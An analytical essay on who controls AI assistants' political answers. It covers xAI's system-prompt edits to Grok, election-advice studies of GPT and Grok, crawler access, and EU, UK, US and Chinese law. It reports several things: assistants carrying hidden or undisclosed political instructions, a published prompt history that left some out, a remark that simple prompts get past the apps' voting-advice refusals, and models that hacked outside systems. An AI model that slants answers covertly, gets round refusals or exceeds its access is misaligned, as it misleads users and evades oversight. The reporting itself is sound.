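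xAI's instructions for Grok in July 2025 took a different approach to sources. Grok had to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but also had to assume that opinions from the media were biased. It was free to make "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them well. OpenAI, by contrast, tells its models to emphasise reliable sources. Two assistants could follow their rules faithfully and still give different accounts of the same immigration bill, because they start with different ideas about whom to trust.

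### How xAI changed Grok

In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about other things, and it also cast doubt on the Holocaust. xAI blamed the South Africa posts on an unauthorised change to the system prompt, and began publishing Grok's prompts. PolitiFact notes that X users had already caught a similar change in February, when someone altered Grok so it would not name Elon Musk in answers about who spreads misinformation.

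The next changes followed a public complaint in June, when an X user objected to Grok saying that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added the instructions about media bias and politically incorrect claims. Days later, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed instructions that had made Grok imitate the tone and views of the posts it was answering.

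xAI released Grok 4 that same week. When users asked it about American immigration policy, it searched for Musk's opinion first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok did not do this for a harmless question about mangoes, and that the official system prompt contained no instruction to search for his views. Outsiders noticed only because they could read Grok's reasoning and see the searches.

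xAI's remedy was another change to the prompt. Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks such changes, found a new line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second change dealt with users who asked Grok for its surname. Grok had been searching the web, finding jokes about its own antisemitic posts and answering "Hitler".

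Willison also pointed out that the text xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from its published prompt history. xAI updated that history by hand, so people could read the published instructions and still not know what Grok had been told.

Because the system prompts xAI had used on different dates were published, New York Times reporters could test Grok under each of them with the same 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that under the prompt from 16 May, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics", but that it answered the question under the prompt from 6 July. Overall, the newspaper found that xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right.

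This case is some of the best evidence for the control view because it connects an owner's complaint, an edit to the instructions and a change in political answers. It also shows how crude this kind of control can be. A few words meant to correct one answer affected many others, and some of the results embarrassed the company within days.

### Opposite advice in 479 elections

More than a year later, Grok and GPT gave almost opposite voting advice. On 21 October 2026, researchers at Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. They used the developer interface, with web search on, and asked about each race three times. They named the race but not the candidates, and told the model to pick one person without hedging. The counts in the table come from 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

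| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) slightly overstates the result in its headline, because the 92% leaves out refusals and other candidates. The two models still differed greatly, with Grok choosing a Republican in 66% of all its answers and GPT choosing a Democrat in 75%. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a model flips an imaginary coin when a user pressures it to take a side. If GPT had chosen by flipping a fair coin, it would have picked about 555 Republicans instead of 29.

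Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. It also reports that GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT sometimes researched the Democrat but not the Republican.

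The researchers then turned search off for 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them and a Republican in one. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is already in the model, while Grok's depends on its searches and sources.

That conclusion is more convincing for GPT than for Grok. A model can refuse to answer and still have a preference, and Grok also writes its own searches, so its training or instructions could have led it to the conservative guides. The researchers found that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that they could neither see nor remove. These may have been hidden instructions, but nobody outside xAI knows what the tokens contained.

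The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI says the test does not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT. Parikh told reporters that simple prompts could get past these refusals and produce similar recommendations. The test also matters for other companies' products, because a business that builds a voting guide on one of these models may unknowingly pass on the model's preference.

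These results count against the convergence view, at least for voting advice. If Democrats used GPT and Republicans used Grok, the assistants would refuse to pick anyone in roughly a quarter of cases. When they did pick a Democrat or a Republican, they would nearly always pick the one from the user's party, even without any information about the user.

### Which pages are open to assistants

Publishers and political parties can influence an assistant without access to the model. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested this during the campaign for Japan's Lower House election. Posing as invented voters with different backgrounds and policy positions, they sent 36,300 requests for voting advice to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

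A voter's opinions affected the models' recommendations far more than their sex or where they lived. Opposing changes to Japan's constitution raised the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points. Two other left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, also opposed the change, but the models still converged on the Communists. Models given no policy positions showed no general preference for the left, and three of the five recommended the governing Liberal Democrats most often.

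Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which web pages were available to the models. Japan's major news organisations block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The Communist Party leaves its website open to them, including its newspaper, which the models often treated as independent journalism. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers.

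The problem with this explanation is that Grok relied on national newspapers more than GPT-5 Mini did, yet recommended the Communists even more readily. Open access may have helped the party without being the main cause. The models could also have learned from older training text that the party is the best-known opponent of changing the constitution. Dutch chatbots similarly seemed to choose the most prominent party on each side.

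Even so, a newspaper that blocks crawlers may lose some of its influence to parties that don't. According to a summary of the study by Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, governments should consider access to content and political neutrality together. Licensing deals could bring newspapers back into assistants' answers, as Apple's partnerships do for a selected few, but the developer's contracts would then help determine which newspapers people read.

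Propagandists could also take advantage of this by publishing free pages written for assistants to find. They would probably have most success on subjects that few reliable pages cover, because assistants mostly debunked well-known foreign propaganda in the tests by NPR and NewsGuard. In the Japanese study, the models had trouble recognising a party's newspaper even though the party published it openly under its own name, so a propaganda site that hid its owner would be harder to recognise.

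The effect of a source can also differ between countries. Letting Grok search X as well as the web moved its Japanese recommendations slightly to the left, with Reiwa gaining 1.9 percentage points. Americans who think of X as right-wing would expect the opposite. A company that adjusted its sources to look balanced in the United States could therefore create a slant elsewhere.

### Governments and advertisers

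A government can influence a model much earlier than a publisher can. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's app has refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. OpenAI cites Tiananmen as an example of a subject its own models must not avoid, because it considers refusing to discuss a controversial event a way of taking sides.

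DeepSeek also releases open-weight models. A foreign company that runs one on its own servers avoids any filter in the Chinese app, but not the effects of the model's training. The company can retrain the model, and outsiders can examine it more thoroughly than a closed one. But someone has to think to test it on Chinese politics, which is easy to forget if the product starts out answering questions about restaurant bookings and only later summarises the news.

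In the United States, pressure also comes from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law and has issued a statement about AI companies that slant their models' answers. An opinion piece in The New Republic complains that the statement's only example of a company that might be tempted to do this for ideological reasons rests on a Fox News story about one person at Anthropic. xAI appears once, in a footnote about advertising claims. If that description is fair, a regulator trying to prevent political slant could introduce it through its choice of targets.

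Advertisers probably care less about an assistant's party politics than about how long people use it. OpenAI, which now carries advertising in ChatGPT, says it intends to train its models to benefit users and not to increase revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Brady and Finkel worried about a gradual drift towards whatever holds attention, and this commitment addresses that worry more directly than a promise that advertisements won't change answers. But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. If a user spends an hour hearing that their anger at the government is justified and rates the conversation highly, the company could easily count that hour as beneficial.

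### What limits the people in control

Users who dislike an assistant's politics can switch to another assistant, but only if they notice a problem. In the eight-week basic income experiment, people whose assistant was secretly arguing with them used it about as much as everyone else did. Competition also does not necessarily reward neutrality, because a company can make money by selling a partisan assistant if enough people want one. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes a comparison of six chatbots that found large differences in how they handled political questions. One of the six was Arya, made by the right-wing social network Gab.

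Outside testers are a stronger check. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Testing this often can reveal that a model's answers changed after an update, even if the company says nothing. It is much harder to find out why they changed, or to catch a slant that appears only when the assistant has stored certain memories about a user.

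Companies also withhold some of the evidence that testers need. OpenAI tells its models to keep system prompts private by default, and not to confirm or deny that confidential instructions exist. In the Japanese study, Gemini searched the web but included links in only 0.1% of its answers, so the researchers could not tell which sources it used. Most tests also use the developer interface, and the Convovo test shows that an app can behave quite differently from its underlying model.

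People who run an open-weight model themselves would avoid a slant that came from hidden instructions or a company's choice of sources, though they would then have to find a search service and decide which sources to trust. They would not avoid a preference like GPT-6.1's, which remained when search was off, because it would be part of the model they downloaded.

Most people will not adjust how their assistant handles politics. Few use even the simple controls that social media companies offer, so an assistant's default behaviour is likely to matter more than any setting. The Federal Trade Commission claims that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. The New Republic traces that figure to Anthropic's research on its own users, so it may not apply to political news. Even if the figure for news were much lower, whoever wrote the default would still determine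 what many users read.

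## The law on assistants that handle news and politics

Few laws limit how a company sets an assistant's default behaviour on politics. Most of the relevant rules come from product safety, platform regulation, advertising law and government purchasing, and each covers only some assistants or some of what they do.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in the EU | 2 February 2025 |
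| EU AI Act, duties for systems meant to influence votes | Mainly the system's provider | 2 December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Very large platforms and search engines | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| European Media Freedom Act, protection of media content | Very large platforms | 8 August 2025 |
| EU regulation on political advertising | Sponsors, and companies that prepare or publish ads | 10 October 2025 |
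| US guidance on "unbiased AI" | Federal agencies, and their vendors by contract | 11 December 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | 29 September 2026 |
| China's measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | 15 August 2023 |

### Manipulation and elections

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

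The harm condition makes the ban hard to apply to politics. An assistant with hidden instructions to argue about basic income, like the one in the eight-week trial, might well count as deceptive. But that assistant hardly changed anyone's opinion, and few people would call its effect a significant harm. The Act also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up small effects on millions of voters, but it would have to prove effects that researchers can barely detect in a controlled trial.

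A separate part of the Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will not yet apply during the French presidential election in spring 2027.

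A general assistant may fall outside this category, because "intended" refers to the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant and prohibits political campaigning with it, so ChatGPT is probably outside the category even when voters ask it whom to vote for, as the Dutch data protection authority did in its test. If a political party turned the same model into a canvassing chatbot, the chatbot would fall inside the category, and the Act would treat the party as its provider. The category also covers only influence on voting, so an assistant that slanted every answer about an immigration bill could fall outside it if no election or referendum was at stake.

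The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply regardless of a product's intended purpose. Developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show compliance by following a code of practice from July 2025, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks. These rules come closer to covering everyday assistants, but the code lets developers decide how much risk they will accept, and Meta declined to sign it.

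Rules that require bots to identify themselves do little about political slant. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that pose as people to influence a vote. The AI Act imposes a broader duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Users of ChatGPT or Grok already know this, and an assistant that identifies itself as AI can still give a one-sided account of a bill.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

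The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines in the EU to look for risks in their services. The European Commission confirmed that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, dated 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Claude and the Gemini app are therefore not in it, though two older services, Google Search and X, are.

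Under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI must, by January 2027, assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks to electoral processes, civic discourse, fundamental rights and public security, among other things. Civic discourse covers politics between elections. Outside auditors must check the company's compliance every year, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These rules do not ban a political slant, but OpenAI has to look for one and choose a reasonable response, and the Commission can object if it thinks the response is inadequate.

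It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, describes it as covering ChatGPT's retrieval function but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less certain. They point out that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions in the decision. OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which they think could include the chat function.

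The answer affects how much political slant OpenAI would have to examine. GPT-6.1 Sol still preferred Democratic candidates when researchers turned its search off. On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to examine which pages ChatGPT finds about a candidate but could ignore a preference that appears without a search. The broad reading seems more workable, because the same model writes the response whether or not it has searched.

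Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect the risk assessment to cover media pluralism, including how ChatGPT's choice of citations affects publishers. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study such risks. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can request publicly accessible data from the service, which excludes private conversations, where an assistant's answers are most likely to reflect what it remembers about a user.

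The DSA also requires designated services to offer at least one version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling. Nobody has settled whether an answer shaped by a user's saved memories counts as a recommendation. If it does, Europeans would have a legal right to an unpersonalised version. ChatGPT users can already turn memory off, but a legal right would stop OpenAI from removing that option.

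### Media freedom and political advertising

The European Media Freedom Act gives news organisations some protection from large platforms. Before a very large platform restricts a recognised outlet's content for breaking its terms, it must explain why and normally give the outlet 24 hours to reply. This duty does not apply to search engines, so it does not cover ChatGPT, which has been designated as one. The rule was also designed for posts and videos that an outlet uploads itself, whereas an assistant that reads a newspaper's article about the immigration bill and leaves it out of the answer has not taken anything down.

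From May 2027, the same Act will give people a right to change the default settings on devices and interfaces that control access to media services, so that they can choose which services they see first. The right covers services that provide programmes, such as television and radio. A viewer will be able to rearrange the channels on a smart television's home screen, but the right probably won't extend to the sources used in a written morning briefing.

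The EU's regulation on political advertising requires labels that show who paid for an ad and which election or law it concerns. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads only if people provided the data directly and explicitly agreed to that use. The regulation also bans profiling people by characteristics such as religion or political opinion. It covers messages designed to influence legislation as well as votes, so a paid message about an immigration bill inside a chatbot's answer would need a label.

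Unpaid slant is harder to classify. The definition of an ad includes messages an organisation produces in-house, so a regulator could argue that an owner who instructs an assistant to support a bill is advertising. But the message must be designed to have political influence, which excludes a preference the model picked up from its training text. An owner could also say that the instructions were meant to make answers more accurate, as Musk did when he complained about Grok's sources.

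OpenAI has announced that it will let advertisers place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the company will have to publish a searchable record of the ads and include its advertising system in its risk assessment. These requirements should help researchers study who advertises in ChatGPT. They will do less to reveal the gradual drift towards pleasing users that Brady and Finkel fear, because that drift can happen without ads.

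### British rules on search, summaries and broadcasting

Britain treats AI news summaries mostly as a competition issue. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for its conduct. The decision covered the AI summaries above Google's results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the authority proposed that publishers be able to keep their articles out of these summaries without disappearing from ordinary search results, and that Google rank results fairly.

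An opt-out gives publishers more power to negotiate payment, but it could make the summaries worse. If British newspapers opted out and campaign groups did not, a summary about immigration could depend more on those groups, much as Miyazaki and Hall think happened with party websites in Japan.

The Online Safety Act applies to assistants that search the web, but it mostly concerns illegal content and harm to children. It can cover a foreign government's covert interference, but not an ordinary mistake about a party's policy. British television and radio news must be duly impartial, and broadcasters may not carry paid political advertising. These duties do not apply to an assistant that relays the news, so it could condense a broadcaster's balanced report into three sentences that favour one side without breaking any impartiality rule.

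British law protects access to radio, one kind of news source. The Media Act 2024 allows the government to designate voice assistants that must play a licensed British station when a user asks for it. A similar rule for text assistants would require them to use a newspaper the user had named, but it would not help users who never name one.

### "Ideological neutrality" in American purchasing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order bars federal agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", which it takes to include diversity, equity and inclusion.

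The 2025 US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

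Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask vendors for at least four things:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

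Agencies can also request the system prompt, details of post-training and filters, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political requests. They should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance does not bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May for putting the principles into its contracts.

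The word "intentionally" greatly narrows the neutrality rule. A political lean that came from training text, or from the tastes of the people who rated answers, would not break it. GPT-6.1's preference for Democrats might therefore be acceptable if nobody at OpenAI intended it. A developer could also keep a deliberate slant by making it visible to users. On this reading, the guidance is largely a disclosure rule, under which vendors give agencies, but not the public, some of the information that outside testers lack.

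Critics object that the government is setting political content while claiming to remove it. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology. The guidance sets no score that a model must reach to count as neutral, so officials have wide discretion, and a vendor that wants government contracts has a reason to avoid answers they may dislike. The vendor may apply the same caution to the model everyone else uses, because maintaining two versions costs more.

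The government could reply that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that a vendor can satisfy a federal agency with a separate system prompt. That is a fair answer for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, but less convincing for a chatbot that explains public policy to citizens on an agency's website. A later administration could also keep the procedure and replace the list of unacceptable ideologies with its own.

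### The First Amendment, the states and the accord

A federal law that held every assistant to the same standard of neutrality would probably violate the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated the way platforms select and arrange posts as expression, and wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". The Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce, but nothing comparable limits the number of assistants.

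Courts have not decided whether a model's answers are speech under the First Amendment. The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a choice made by AI would express any person's view. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that a Character.AI chatbot's output was protected speech.

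Companies probably have the best claim to free-speech protection when they have written rules for how their models should treat politics, because such rules resemble a newspaper's editorial policy. If so, the companies that shape their assistants' politics most deliberately could be the hardest to regulate. Users also have a constitutional interest in receiving information, even if nobody counts as the speaker.

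Requiring companies to disclose their rules is legally safer than requiring particular answers, but courts can still block such a requirement. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the law probably compelled the companies to speak about controversial subjects. A law requiring developers to publish their exact system prompts might survive more easily than one requiring them to describe their own bias.

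Consumer protection law could apply to some assistants with a hidden slant, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that promises a neutral product and secretly sells a partisan one. The commission would have to show that the promise was false, which is difficult without an agreed definition of "neutral."

The federal government and the states also disagree about who may regulate AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on new state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require models to alter "truthful outputs". The order cites Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as one that might force models to give false answers.

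An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the dispute depends on courts and Congress. The White House (2026) published a national framework that asks Congress to override many state AI laws, but it was still a proposal in July. State laws on AI and elections have mostly targeted faked images and recordings of candidates, not slanted answers. Even these laws have faced First Amendment challenges, and a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election content in August 2025.

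For now, the federal government relies heavily on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump described the one-page text as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves room for later laws.

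The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord responded to safety failures, including models that hacked outside systems, so auditors could complete their work without testing how a model answers questions about political topics such as immigration. But if their task included it, auditors with access to a company's system prompts and training methods could also check for hidden political instructions with little extra work.

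### China's content rules

Companies offering AI services in China must follow government rules on their models' political answers, which American law makes it hard for the government to impose. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those that generate text, images and audio, but not to models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

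In technical requirements from 2024, the authorities turn these values into tests. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and culture. To pass, a model therefore has to give acceptable answers to some political questions.

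Chinese law also controls the supply of news. Services that publish or recommend news need a licence, and recommendation services may distribute news only from officially approved outlets. An assistant that followed these rules could report its sources faithfully and still give users only the government's version of an event. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expected AI to have larger effects in this situation.

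The same system gives users some rights that Americans lack. Since 2022, Chinese recommendation services have had to let people turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the software uses to describe them. These rights resemble the DSA's option for recommendations without profiling. They protect users from a company's guesses about their interests but do not reduce the government's control over the content, so user settings alone do not address the control view's concerns.

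### Proposals to give users more control

The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that companies holding sensitive personal data should owe their users duties of care and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. If these duties covered personal agents, they could stop a company from secretly promoting its owner's politics or choosing stories mainly to keep someone reading. They would give legal backing to Kapoor and colleagues' proposal for agent advocates.

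Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. News raises an even harder problem, because a client can usually tell a lawyer what counts as success, but a court would struggle to decide whether a conservative user is better served by conservative news or by a mixture. A duty of loyalty could require flattery for users who want it if loyalty means obedience, and a judge would have to decide what users' real interests are if it means serving those instead. A narrower duty not to take hidden political instructions from anyone other than the user would avoid most of these problems, though it would not cover unintended slant.

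A second reform would let people move an agent's memory to a rival agent. European data protection law already gives them a right to take the personal data they have provided to a company. This right probably covers what someone typed in a conversation, but regulators have interpreted it to exclude conclusions the company drew from that data. If an agent had inferred that its user skips stories about taxes and trusts one columnist, a new agent would have to learn this from scratch.

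The EU's Digital Markets Act has stronger rules on moving data, but they apply only to companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". ChatGPT is not subject to them, though Vermeulen and Lemoine think a designation is no longer far-fetched if OpenAI meets the thresholds.

The main danger is that a portable file would also be easy to steal or misuse. It could contain years of political opinions and private facts about friends and relatives who never agreed to the transfer. It could also give the new agent a user's mistaken beliefs, or material that someone had planted in the old agent's memory. Letting users inspect and edit the file first would help, but people who rarely change a setting are unlikely to read thousands of saved memories. A new agent could instead import only a short list of preferences that its user had approved.

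Independent agents also need access to the places where people read and post. The American ruling in favour of Perplexity's shopping agent did not require sites to cooperate. A law could require large platforms to let a user's chosen agent read whatever the user can read. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already requires gatekeepers to open some functions to competitors, and in January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify what Google must share with rival AI services.

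Publishers have good reason to oppose a general right of access. If an agent reads an article and delivers only its main points, the publisher pays for the reporting but might show no ads and gain no subscribers. An access rule could therefore reduce the supply of the journalism that agents need. Limiting the right to social platforms and to articles the user already pays for would reduce the damage. But social platforms also hold other people's posts, and a user's permission to read a friend's post does not obviously extend to a company that wants to store it.

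Outside audits have the most support in existing law, because the DSA requires them and the signatories of the White House accord have promised them. An auditor with access to a company's systems could compare the instructions the company publishes with the ones it uses, and test whether users with different saved beliefs get different facts. People without that access cannot do this reliably with Grok or ChatGPT today.

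Someone would still have to choose the standard, and that choice could influence political answers everywhere. An audit that penalised any departure from the midpoint between the parties would push models away from expert findings that one party rejected. A government that appointed the auditors could use them to punish assistants that criticised it. The risk would be smaller if auditors published measurements rather than verdicts. They could report how often a model refused each side's requests, how its answers changed with a user's politics, and what changed after each update. Auditors could still choose their questions unfairly, so more than one group would need the same access.
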